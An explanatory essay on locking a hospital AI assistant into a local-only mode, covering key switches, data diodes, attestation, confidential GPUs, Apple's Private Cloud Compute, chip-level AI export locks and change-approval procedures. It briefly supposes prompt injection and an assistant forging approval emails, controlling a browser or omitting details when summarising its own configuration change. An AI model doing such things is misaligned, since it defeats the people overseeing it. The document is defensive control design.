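Suppose the ward server had a key switch with LOCAL and CONNECTED positions, which the assistant's software read. An injected instruction could not turn the key, but an attacker who took over the assistant's program could ignore the key's position. A doctor might also turn it to CONNECTED for one literature search, get called away, and leave it there all night.

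### European rules for mode selectors

From January 2027, new machinery in the EU must meet *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). Its section on operating modes covers machines whose modes need different safeguards, such as a robot that works behind a fence in production but with the gate open during setup. Such a machine must have a selector that people can lock in each position. Each position must be easy to identify and correspond to a single mode.

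The selected mode overrides every other mode, but not the emergency stop, so anyone can stop the machine at any time. This is the same compromise as in a one-way lock. If a mode lets the machine run with a guard open, the selector must also disable the other modes and allow dangerous movements only under reduced risk and while someone keeps holding a control.

However, a manufacturer can replace the selector with another method that limits certain functions to certain operators. An access code could qualify, so the regulation doesn't require a circuit-breaking switch, or even a physical one.

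It does require a machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the installed software or its configuration. The machine must also be able to show which software it needs to operate safely. The log of interventions and of safety software versions loaded after the sale must remain available for five years after each upload, so that authorities can check compliance.

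Logging legitimate changes is sensible because authorised technicians also make mistakes. But if the same firmware runs the machine and writes the log, malware like TRITON might be able to suppress the entry. The European Union also requires a machine's instructions to account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and leaving a key in the programming position seems an obvious example.

The ward assistant isn't machinery, so these rules wouldn't apply to it. The hospital could still copy two of them by giving each mode its own switch position and recording every change on a computer that the assistant can't write to.

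### Hardwired protection in nuclear plants

DI&C-ISG-04, one of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's interim staff guides on digital controls, covers communications between safety systems and other equipment. It advises plants to prevent changes to safety software during operation by using hardwired interlocks or physically disconnecting the maintenance equipment.

Reactor safety systems have several redundant *divisions*, so that if one fails, the others can still shut the reactor down. The guide allows an engineer's workstation to change certain settings, such as the value that triggers a shutdown, under limited conditions. But a physical restriction must prevent the workstation from changing more than one division at a time. The plant can unplug a cable, or install a key switch that disconnects the data circuit or blocks it with hardwired logic. The guide rejects any method that relies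 on software to disconnect the workstation.

An example of hardwired logic is an AND gate, a simple circuit with two inputs. Let *k* be 1 when the key is turned and 0 when it isn't, and let *d* be the next bit of data from the workstation. The gate's output is

*y* = *k* × *d*

When *k* is 0, *y* is 0 for every *d*, and the safety system receives nothing. No message can change *k*, because only the switch is wired to that input. The gate has no memory or firmware for an attacker to alter.

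If the switch at the petrochemical plant had worked this way, someone could still have left it in PROGRAM, and the first download would still have succeeded. Turning it to RUN would then have cut off the attackers' messages but left their code in the controller. Different malware could act on a timer without waiting for a message.

No one can turn this kind of switch over the network, even an administrator with a valid password, but anyone holding the key can turn it by hand. A key switch in the cable connecting the ward server to the outside network would give a hospital worried about stolen passwords a lot of protection for very little money.

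### One-way network links

Cutting the circuit also cuts off information that people need. Plant operators want to see a safety controller's readings all day, even though nobody should be able to send it commands. A *data diode*, a network link that carries data in only one direction, makes this possible. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has nothing to transmit with, so nobody can reverse the link by changing its settings.

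Most network software depends on replies. When a program sends a file, the receiving computer normally confirms each part, and the sender repeats anything that got lost. A diode can't carry these confirmations back. Systems that use one therefore have a computer on each side to handle the usual two-way exchange locally, and only the data passes through the diode. The sender often adds spare data for repairing errors, or sends everything more than once, but it still gets no confirmation that the file arrived.

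*Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, describes two ways US plants isolate their critical systems. Some have an air gap, with no network connection. Others use hardware isolation devices between the control systems and the office computers. A data diode can serve as one of these devices.

The right direction for the diode depends on what needs protecting. A power plant points it outward, so that readings can leave and commands can't enter. The ward would point it inward, so that new guidelines and the nightly copy of the drug database could reach the server but patient records could not leave by that route. This is close to the Bell–LaPadula rules in physical form.

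An inward diode has two drawbacks. It lets in malicious text as well as useful guidelines, so a planted instruction could still corrupt a summary. A failed update also looks the same as a night with no update, so doctors could end up reading last month's drug doses. The hospital could number the updates and have the ward server display a warning when one is missing.

The diode also can't stop data from leaving through other connections. The server needs a two-way connection to the nurses' computers, and if one of them is also on the internet, patient text can leave through it.

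### The dispute over wireless hardware in voting machines

Removing the network hardware avoids the problem of who holds the key. In 2021, US election officials and security experts argued over whether to require this for voting machines or to accept disabled wireless parts.

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that certifies voting systems, unanimously adopted version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines on 10 February 2021. States decide whether to use the EAC's guidelines, and about 46% reported doing so in a 2024 survey that the Election Assistance Commission (2025) cites.

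A tracked-changes version of the Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines 2.0* (2021) shows how the text changed from the 2020 draft.

| | 2020 draft | Text before the commissioners in February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless | Voting systems must not be capable of establishing wireless connections | The same rule "as provided in this section", with a note that permits wireless hardware if it "cannot be used", for example because no drivers are present |
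| External networks | Voting systems must not be capable of connecting | Voting systems must not be configured to connect |

The text suggests disabling wireless by methods such as changing the system's configuration, disconnecting the antenna, or removing the hardware. Anyone who takes over the operating system may be able to reverse a configuration change, but putting a radio back requires physical access to the machine.

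More than twenty computer security and election experts opposed the change, according to Free Speech For People's *Statement Responding to EAC Memo on VVSG 2.0* (2021). They argued that a radio inside the machine lets attackers reach it from a distance, and that voters would trust the machines less. The advocacy group also cited a 2019 meeting at which a representative of the national standards institute spoke of removing wireless capability from the voting system. The broadcaster VOA reported that seven of the 35 members of the EAC's advisory board, including its chair, complained that the commission had "substantially altered" the standards they approved.

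Free Speech For People's *Comments on VVSG 2.0* (2023) quotes Virginia's 2015 findings on a voting machine called WINVote. The machine had a setting to turn wireless off, but its network interface stayed on when officials used that setting.

The commission answered its critics in the Election Assistance Commission's *Dispelling Misinformation about VVSG 2.0*. It argued that the 2020 draft had already included instructions for documenting how wireless was disabled, which would make no sense under a ban on the hardware. Its practical reasons were stronger:

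- Manufacturers build voting machines from ordinary commercial parts, and parts without wireless are getting harder to find. Custom parts could raise prices a lot.
- Test laboratories would have to confirm that the hardware was absent. Some commercial devices contain parts that their documentation doesn't mention, so a laboratory might have to open them up.
- The guidelines also require a record that voters can check, usually on paper, so that an audit can reveal a changed count however it happened.

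The commission also said it would not certify a machine with working wireless, and would revoke a machine's certification if somebody turned its wireless on. Maurice Turner, a former adviser to the EAC, accepted the compromise because he thought it impractical to find chips without wireless. CyberScoop's *Federal election agency adopts updated voting security standards. Not everyone is happy* quotes him and Kevin Skoglund of Citizens for Better Elections, who found the late edits worrying but intended to hold the EAC to its statement that wireless was banned.

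I find the argument about parts convincing, but not the one about testing. An unknown radio is a problem under either rule, since a manufacturer can't disable a part it doesn't know is there. The commission preferred to combine missing drivers with a physical switch that controls power to the wireless parts, and this was better than the guideline's wording. If the switch really cuts the power, malware can't turn the radio on. But the commission described this for machines in an "active voting configuration", and Free Speech For People objected that officials might then switch wireless on before the polls opened or after they closed.

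The Election Assistance Commission's *Major Updates of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines 2.0* summarises the result as an air gap and no use of wireless technologies. Ohio's own standards go further and prohibit voting machines from containing any wireless hardware or software, according to StateScoop's *Ohio takes tougher line on election tech wireless connectivity*. The commission didn't certify the first system under the new guidelines until July 2025, more than four years after the vote.

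The hospital has less reason to compromise. Election officials can recount the paper if someone tampers with a machine, but the hospital can't recover a letter that has left the building. The hospital also needs only one server, and many servers come without wireless. Someone should still check the management card, which may have its own network port. A visitor could also plug a wireless adapter into a spare USB port, which is partly why the 2020 draft of the voting guidelines had a rule about restricting access to ports.

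### Fuses

Sometimes the part a hospital or manufacturer wants to remove is inside a chip. Many chips contain *fuses*, tiny links that each store one bit. A strong current permanently changes the bit from 0 to 1. Manufacturers use fuses to disable the test connections that engineers need in the factory, to store the key that checks a device's startup software, and to count software versions so that nobody can install an old one.

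Blowing a fuse is irreversible, but the protection may still depend on a program that reads the fuse. Nintendo's Switch game console blows fuses as its system software is updated. At startup, the console compares the number of blown fuses with the number expected for the installed version and won't run if too many have blown, which prevents a return to an older version. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the console's permanent startup code that let people load their own startup program. That program could skip the comparison, leaving the blown fuses unchecked.

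A fuse that directly disconnects a circuit doesn't have this problem. If such a fuse were blown on the outgoing line of the ward server's network chip, no software could make the chip transmit. But the hospital also couldn't repurpose the server later or undo a mistake. A cable that a technician can unplug is usually a better choice for a machine in a locked room. Fuses make more sense when the person the lock restricts owns the machine and can open it.

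### Locks on AI chips

Some proposals would build locks into AI chips. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to certain countries, but smugglers get around the restrictions. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). A lock inside the chip could keep working after the chip changed hands.

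One proposal is an operating licence. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2024), suggests adding a security module that makes the chip's operation depend on a licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. The key would need renewing periodically. In an *offline* version, the chip checks the licence itself and never has to contact a server:

1. The regulator issues a licence for one particular chip, with a limit on time or use, and signs it digitally.
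2. The owner loads the licence into the chip by any convenient route.
3. The security module checks the signature and confirms that nobody has used this licence before.
4. The chip runs until it reaches the limit, then slows down or stops.

An owner who broke the rules would get no further licences. Licences could also benefit honest owners if they led governments to permit more exports. But the scheme depends on keeping the signing key secret, because anyone who steals it can license any chip. The holder of the key can also turn off other people's computers by refusing to renew their licences, which foreign buyers may find unacceptable.

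In 2024, researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, proposed a different limit called the *fixed set*. Chips in the same set could exchange data at full speed, but their connections to chips outside the set would be restricted. The idea relies on developers training large models by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results continually.

Suppose that in each training step, every chip calculates for 1 second and then exchanges 10 gigabytes with the others. At 100 gigabytes per second, the exchange takes 0.1 seconds and the step takes 1.1 seconds. If the link to other sets of chips carries only 1 gigabyte per second, the exchange takes 10 seconds and the step takes 11 seconds. Training then takes ten times as long, even though the chips are as fast as before.

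A fixed set would therefore hinder large training runs while allowing smaller jobs. Developers can weaken this limit by reducing the amount of data the chips exchange. If a new training method needed only a hundredth as much data, the step in this example would again take 1.1 seconds over the slow link. The limit also does little to restrict running a finished model, which often needs only a few chips. Gomes notes that people can already run smaller models on consumer hardware, which controls on data-centre chips wouldn't cover.

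The most ambitious proposal combines these rules in one programmable device. *Flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes a processor on each AI chip that checks whether a computation complies with agreed rules. Bypassing the check without permanently disabling the chip should be infeasible, even with sophisticated physical tampering. Decision-makers should also be able to change the rules without altering the hardware. These aims conflict, because a way to change the rules is also a way to loosen them. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) would address this by requiring the parties to agree on updates through a secure shared procedure and by letting anyone inspect the design.

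Stopping a state from unlocking chips it owns is much harder than keeping a hospital ward's server in LOCAL mode. The hospital can put the server behind a locked door, but a foreign government can take hundreds of chips apart in its own laboratory until it learns how to unlock them.

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Controller key switches, data diodes and fuses | In use |
| Secure hardware in phones, data centres and defence products | In use |
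| Licences that a chip needs in order to operate | In use in some commercial products, but only proposed for enforcing AI rules |
| Estimating a chip's location from signal delays | Proposed, using functions that advanced chips already have |
| Fixed sets | Proposed |
| Programmable rule checks that resist tampering by states | Proposed |

The entry on phones and data centres comes from a second report by CNAS (2024), which recommends public funding for research and easier export terms for chips with approved features. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners could also use the location check to provide evidence that their chips hadn't gone to a restricted buyer. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* expects location checks to be possible with little delay, but warns that other mechanisms may need years of research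 before manufacturers can build them securely. It recommends staged deadlines for manufacturers. Even then, a lock that requires new hardware wouldn't affect chips already in data centres.

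## Verifying the running mode and authorising a change

Someone outside the ward can't verify the assistant's mode by asking it. An attacker who has taken over the program can make the screen read LOCAL, and even a display that hasn't been tampered with shows only the mode the software has recorded. *Attestation* gives better evidence, because hardware in the machine signs a record of the software and configuration the machine started with. The hospital can then give the keys to patient records only to a server that started in LOCAL.

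### How a machine records its startup

A *hash function* H turns a file of any length into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

In a *measured boot*, each piece of startup software hashes the next piece before running it. The machine adds each hash to a register in a security chip by the rule

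new = H(old ‖ H(item))

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. The register starts at zero. Software can add another item to it but can't write a chosen value into it, so the only way to remove an item is to restart the machine and begin again from zero. Each value also depends on every value before it, which lets one register represent the whole startup in order.

Suppose the ward server measures four items. The columns compare a normal start with one after somebody has edited the mode.

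| Item | Register if the file has `mode: local` | Register if the file has `mode: connected` |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | *r*₁ | *r*₁ |
| Kernel and boot options | *r*₂ | *r*₂ |
| Assistant program and local model | *r*₃ | *r*₃ |
| Configuration file | *r*₄ = H(*r*₃ ‖ H(local file)) | *r*₄′ = H(*r*₃ ‖ H(connected file)) |

The final values differ even though the software is identical in both cases. The attacker can't undo the difference by adding more items, because he would have to find one that brings the register back to *r*₄.

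This works only if the measurement includes the configuration. If the server measured the first three items and then read the mode from an unmeasured file, both columns would end at *r*₃. On the Arm processors that Abdollahi and colleagues used for Airlock, the initial measurement of a virtual machine includes the kernel and its command-line arguments, and software can add measurements later. A mode given on the command line would therefore be in the initial measurement, but if the assistant's startup code read the mode from a file, that code would have to add a measurement of it. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Deploying confidential containers on bare metal* describes startup data that can include a policy file to replace the default. Anyone checking such a container needs to know whether its evidence covers that file.

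Nothing can measure the first program in the chain before it runs, so the verifier has to trust it. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* calls this program the root of trust for measurement. In one of Google's types of virtual machine, the root is the machine's firmware. A virtual security chip stores the measurements and signs the reports. A customer who checks one of these reports therefore still relies on Google.

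### Releasing the keys to patient records

The hospital can encrypt the patient records and keep the key on a separate computer, the *verifier*. When the ward server starts:

1. The verifier sends it a random number, called a *challenge*.
2. The server's security chip signs the challenge, the register and a new public key that the server has just created. The private half of that new key never leaves the server.
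3. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the challenge is the one it sent.
4. It compares the register with *r*₄, the value the hospital recorded when it approved LOCAL.
5. If they match, it encrypts the records key with the server's new public key and sends it.

If somebody has changed the mode to CONNECTED, the comparison in step 4 fails and the verifier doesn't release the key. The assistant may still start and reach the internet, but it can't read the records. The verifier can also alert the people who approved LOCAL to the change.

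The challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The new public key protects against a server in CONNECTED that forwards the challenge to a second server in LOCAL and returns that server's report. The report would be genuine, but only the second server could decrypt the key. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a similar temporary key for delivering secrets to virtual machines with AI chips. The party releasing the secrets must first verify the processor, the startup sequence and the attached chips.

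Withholding the key doesn't protect text that a nurse types or pastes into the chat. To protect that text, her computer would have to check the server's evidence before sending anything.

The mode also has to stay locked after the server receives the key. If an administrator could hot-reload the configuration from LOCAL to CONNECTED, the server would already hold the key, and the register would still contain *r*₄ unless the software added the change to it.

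### Confidential-computing modes on NVIDIA's GPUs

Most large AI models run on *GPUs*, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Some of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode meant to protect the data on the chip from whoever runs the computer around it. NVIDIA's software catalogue describes three settings. With `on`, the GPU encrypts data sent to and from the processor and turns off its performance counters, among other protections. The `devtools` setting lifts the blocks on debugging tools. With `off`, the GPU has none of these protections.

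NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers* explains how an administrator changes the setting on Kubernetes. She can choose a default for all servers or put a label such as `nvidia.com/cc.mode=on` on one server, and the label takes precedence. A cluster whose default is `on` can therefore still contain a server with the protection off. Once she has made the change:

1. A program called the Confidential Computing Manager removes NVIDIA's other management components from the server.
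2. It disconnects the GPU from its current driver.
3. It changes the mode and resets the GPU.
4. It brings the other components back.

The change takes one or two minutes. The manager doesn't stop users' own work, so the administrator must first make sure that none is running.

Three labels then show the requested mode, the mode last applied to the hardware, and whether the server is ready for confidential work. If the first two match, the change succeeded. These labels are useful to an administrator, but an outsider has no reason to believe them. The same is true of the command in Google Cloud's instructions that prints "CC status: ON" on the machine itself.

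The signed evidence is more informative. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result of a check includes:

- whether the report contains the verifier's challenge
- whether the measurements match the reference values
- whether Secure Boot is on and debugging is off
- the driver and firmware versions
- whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind the signatures

None of these identifies the AI model or the agent's tools. A GPU in `on` mode could run the assistant in either LOCAL or CONNECTED, so the hospital would need the register as well as this evidence.

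The verifier also has to fetch reference values and certificate status from outside services. The ward server can't do that without an outbound connection, but it can send its evidence to a connected verifier elsewhere in the building. According to NVIDIA's deployment guide, the attestation service usually runs in a separate, trusted environment.

Outsiders can't check the whole design behind these reports because NVIDIA's system is proprietary and lacks public specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to use scattered sources to reconstruct how the protection works on one generation of chips. A valid report is therefore good evidence that a GPU matches what NVIDIA released, but weaker evidence that the release is secure.

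### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple faced a version of the hospital's problem on a much larger scale. Its devices handle some AI requests locally and send harder ones to larger models in a data centre. Those models can't work on encrypted text, so the servers have to decrypt personal data. In 2024 Apple introduced servers that are supposed to prevent even Apple's staff from seeing this data.

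Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists "no privileged runtime access" among its requirements. Staff must not be able to bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage, or expand their access while a server is running, for example by loading more software. Apple left out remote shells and debugging tools, and the servers can't enter Developer Mode. A security processor loads a signed list of permitted programs, which nobody, including administrators, can change at runtime. The logs can contain only types of entry that Apple specified in advance.

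The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose evidence it has verified can read it, and it accepts a server only if the measurements of its software appear in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection. A hospital could use the same arrangement to protect what the nurse types into the chat.

Apple publishes the software as well as its measurements, because the measurements would be of little use if nobody could see the software they describe. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log, download each release and start it in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it, so devices may trust a version that no outsider has examined yet.

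Apple can still change what the servers do by approving a new release. The design prevents Apple from making that change on a running server or keeping it out of the log. Some behaviour can change at runtime, though. Apple's security guide has a chapter on properties that operators can configure while a server runs, according to a contents list captured by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policy pages. This doesn't contradict Apple's requirement, which forbids only changes that widen privileged access, but an outside reviewer should look closely at what those properties control.

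The measurements can't reveal a tampered chip either. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) reports on the company's controls over its provisioning system.

In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA's confidential computing. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the evidence for components that could leak user data depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one vendor's mistake or stolen signing key should not be enough to fake a report. Not all the protections were in place at the start, and Apple planned to phase them in over a summer preview. Devices still accept only Apple-approved software.

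### What startup evidence can't show

Attestation does not prove that "measured software remains uncompromised", as Abdollahi and colleagues put it. Suppose the ward server starts in LOCAL at 8:00 and receives the records key. At 10:00 the assistant opens a referral letter that exploits a flaw in its program, and the attacker takes control of the program in memory. If the verifier sends a new challenge at 11:00, the security chip signs it together with the same *r*₄, so the new signature covers a measurement taken three hours earlier.

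NVIDIA recommends regular attestation. That would catch a server restarted in a different mode, but not the attack at 10:00, so the firewall outside the server still matters because it limits where the attacker can send the records. Restarting the server every night would also remove code that exists only in memory. Apple does something similar on a smaller scale by regularly recycling the memory that handles requests.

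A matching value also doesn't mean that the approved configuration was a good one. If the vendor's version of LOCAL falls back to the cloud model when the local one fails, *r*₄ includes that rule, and the verifier will accept it every morning. The values for old, flawed versions also need to be removed from the verifier's list of accepted values, or a server that an attacker has rolled back to one of those versions will pass the check.

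### Making a legitimate change

Suppose the pharmacy department wants the ward assistant to query the national drug database directly, because the nightly copy can be a day behind when a manufacturer recalls a drug. The change would add a network destination to LOCAL, so it is a widening. The hospital could handle it in seven steps.

1. **Request.** A pharmacist writes down the permission she wants, the reason and how long the ward will need it. She uses a system that the assistant can't write to.
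2. **Approval.** Two people outside the ward review the request and sign it with hardware keys that they have to touch.
3. **New configuration.** A technician creates a new file with its own version number and leaves the running one alone. He calculates the register value it should produce.
4. **Tests.** A spare server runs the new configuration with invented letters. The testers confirm that the assistant can reach the drug database and nothing else, including when the local model is off.
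5. **Restart.** The ward agrees on a time, staff finish their work, and the technician restarts the server with the new file.
6. **Fresh evidence.** The verifier sends a new challenge, compares the answer with the new value and releases the key.
7. **Log entry.** A separate computer stores the request, the approvals, the old and new values, the test results and the time.

The approval has to come from someone the assistant can't impersonate. An email from the head of IT is not enough, because an assistant with access to a mailbox can write one. Clicking "approve" in a browser is no better if the assistant can control the browser. Approval is much harder to fake if a person has to touch a hardware key on a computer the assistant can't reach.

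The approvers can still be misled about what they are signing, for example if the assistant summarises its own change and leaves something out. Ordinary software should instead compare the old and new configurations and list everything in A(new) that is not in A(LOCAL). Here the list should contain only permission to read from the drug database, and any other entry would be a reason to stop.

The verifier's list of accepted values is now part of the lock. Anyone who can add a value to it can authorise any mode, however carefully the hospital protects the configuration file. So the approvers should control the list, and the technician should not be able to edit it. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a useful model for the accompanying paperwork. It has a row for each part of a confidential system, such as the processor, the GPU mode and the Kubernetes settings,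 and each row names who is responsible for that part.

### Testing a lock before it becomes permanent

A strong lock also makes mistakes hard to undo. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, dealt with this problem in *Vault Lock*, a feature of its Glacier storage service that lets a company enforce a rule such as "nobody may delete these records for seven years", even against its own administrators.

Locking a storage vault takes two steps. The customer first attaches a policy to the vault and receives a lock ID, and the policy takes full effect for a trial of up to 24 hours. According to AWS's *Locking a Vault by Using the Amazon Glacier Console*, the customer then uses the lock ID to complete the lock if satisfied with the tests. A customer who finds a mistake can stop and start again. If nobody completes the lock before the trial ends, the service deletes the policy.

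After a customer completes the lock, nobody can change or delete the policy. When a customer asked what would happen if the law on keeping records later changed, AWS confirmed that customers can abort a lock only before completing it. AWS also recommends locking an empty vault before uploading anything to it, so a bad policy can't trap existing records.

The trial is useful because it enforces the real policy. Many trial modes only log what they would have blocked, as OpenShell does by default for some network rules, so people find out what breaks only when enforcement begins. Requiring a second deliberate action also prevents someone from making a rule permanent with one careless click.

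The hospital should copy this with two changes. A day is too short for a ward, because a fault might appear only at the weekend, when different staff are working, so a week or two would be better. The hospital also needs a safer result than Vault Lock's, which leaves the vault without the policy if nobody completes the process before the trial expires. On the ward, an expired trial should restore the old LOCAL. The verifier could accept the new value until a set date and keep the old one on its list. If nobody confirms the change by then, the new value expires and the server has to restart with the old configuration to get its key.

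A trial is good at finding rules that are too strict, because staff complain when something stops working, but it is likely to miss rules that are too loose, because nobody complains about an extra permission. Tests with invented letters have to come before the trial, since a real letter cannot be recovered once it leaks.

The hospital should make the final lock less permanent than Amazon's. Glacier customers may need to prove that nobody could have deleted a record, but the ward will eventually need a newer model or a security update.

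### Slower repairs and more downtime

A security update changes the program and therefore the register, so the verifier will reject the repaired server until someone approves the new value. Suppose the vendor issues twelve security updates a year and the seven steps take five days. The ward would spend sixty days a year running software with a flaw that the vendor has already announced. A faster route that took one day would reduce this to twelve days.

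A faster route is reasonable for an update that adds no permissions. Comparing A(new) with A(LOCAL) would show no additions, so the approvers could accept a shorter set of tests and run the rest afterwards. But the comparison covers only the configuration, and a vendor could hide a new feature in a repair, so the network block would still have to be in place. While the update awaits approval, the security team can use the one-way lock to turn off the affected tool without approval.

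Diagnosing a fault also takes longer. NVIDIA (2025) notes that confidential mode blocks developer tools and can complicate recovery. If the secure session between driver and GPU ends, the GPU needs a reset before it can start another. If someone clears the GPU's ready state after attestation, the driver won't load until they reset the whole virtual machine. The hospital could investigate in `devtools` mode on the spare server, using invented letters, and set the verifier to withhold real keys from any machine with debugging on.

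The verifier can also fail. Intel runs a verification service that passes GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's doesn't issue a result, and if NVIDIA's is slow, the challenge may expire before the answer arrives. This is the right way to fail, but it means a fault in another company's data centre can leave a ward without its assistant.

How much an outage matters depends on how long the records key lasts. If the server must renew the key hourly, a two-hour outage stops the assistant. If the key lasts a day, the ward wouldn't notice the same outage unless the server restarted, but an attacker who took control of the server could keep using the key for up to a day. A second verifier in the building would help if the first one broke, but not if the fault were at NVIDIA.

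### Emergency overrides

Many organisations keep a *break-glass* account, which lets an administrator bypass the usual controls in an emergency. For example, if the local model fails during a major accident, a doctor might want the cloud model immediately, without waiting for two signatures and a week of testing.

Apple decided against giving administrators access that bypasses all other controls, because such access is "exceptionally difficult" to limit while it is in use. A well-meaning administrator who copies a server's data during an outage may also copy personal data. Ransomware attackers also try to steal administrators' passwords because they give this kind of access.

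If an approved change takes five days and the override takes five minutes, people will start to use the override for changes that are merely inconvenient to delay. A technician might use it for a missing drug update, find that nothing bad happens, and use it again the next month. The assistant would then be unlocked in practice despite the hospital's strict procedure, and an attacker could unlock it by copying what the technician does, without having to defeat the lock.

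The hospital can avoid most of this by limiting overrides to what an emergency requires. The one-way lock already lets staff switch the assistant off without an override. If doctors urgently need the cloud model for a general medical question, an override could start CONNECTED on a spare machine while the verifier continued to release the records key only to LOCAL, so the override wouldn't give anyone a way to send the records out.

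If the hospital still wants an override that covers patient records, the override should require two people with separate hardware keys, alert the people who approved LOCAL, and end with a restart after a few hours. Someone should review every use the next working day. More than one or two uses a year would suggest that the ordinary procedure is too slow, and shortening it would probably improve security more than a sterner warning on the override.
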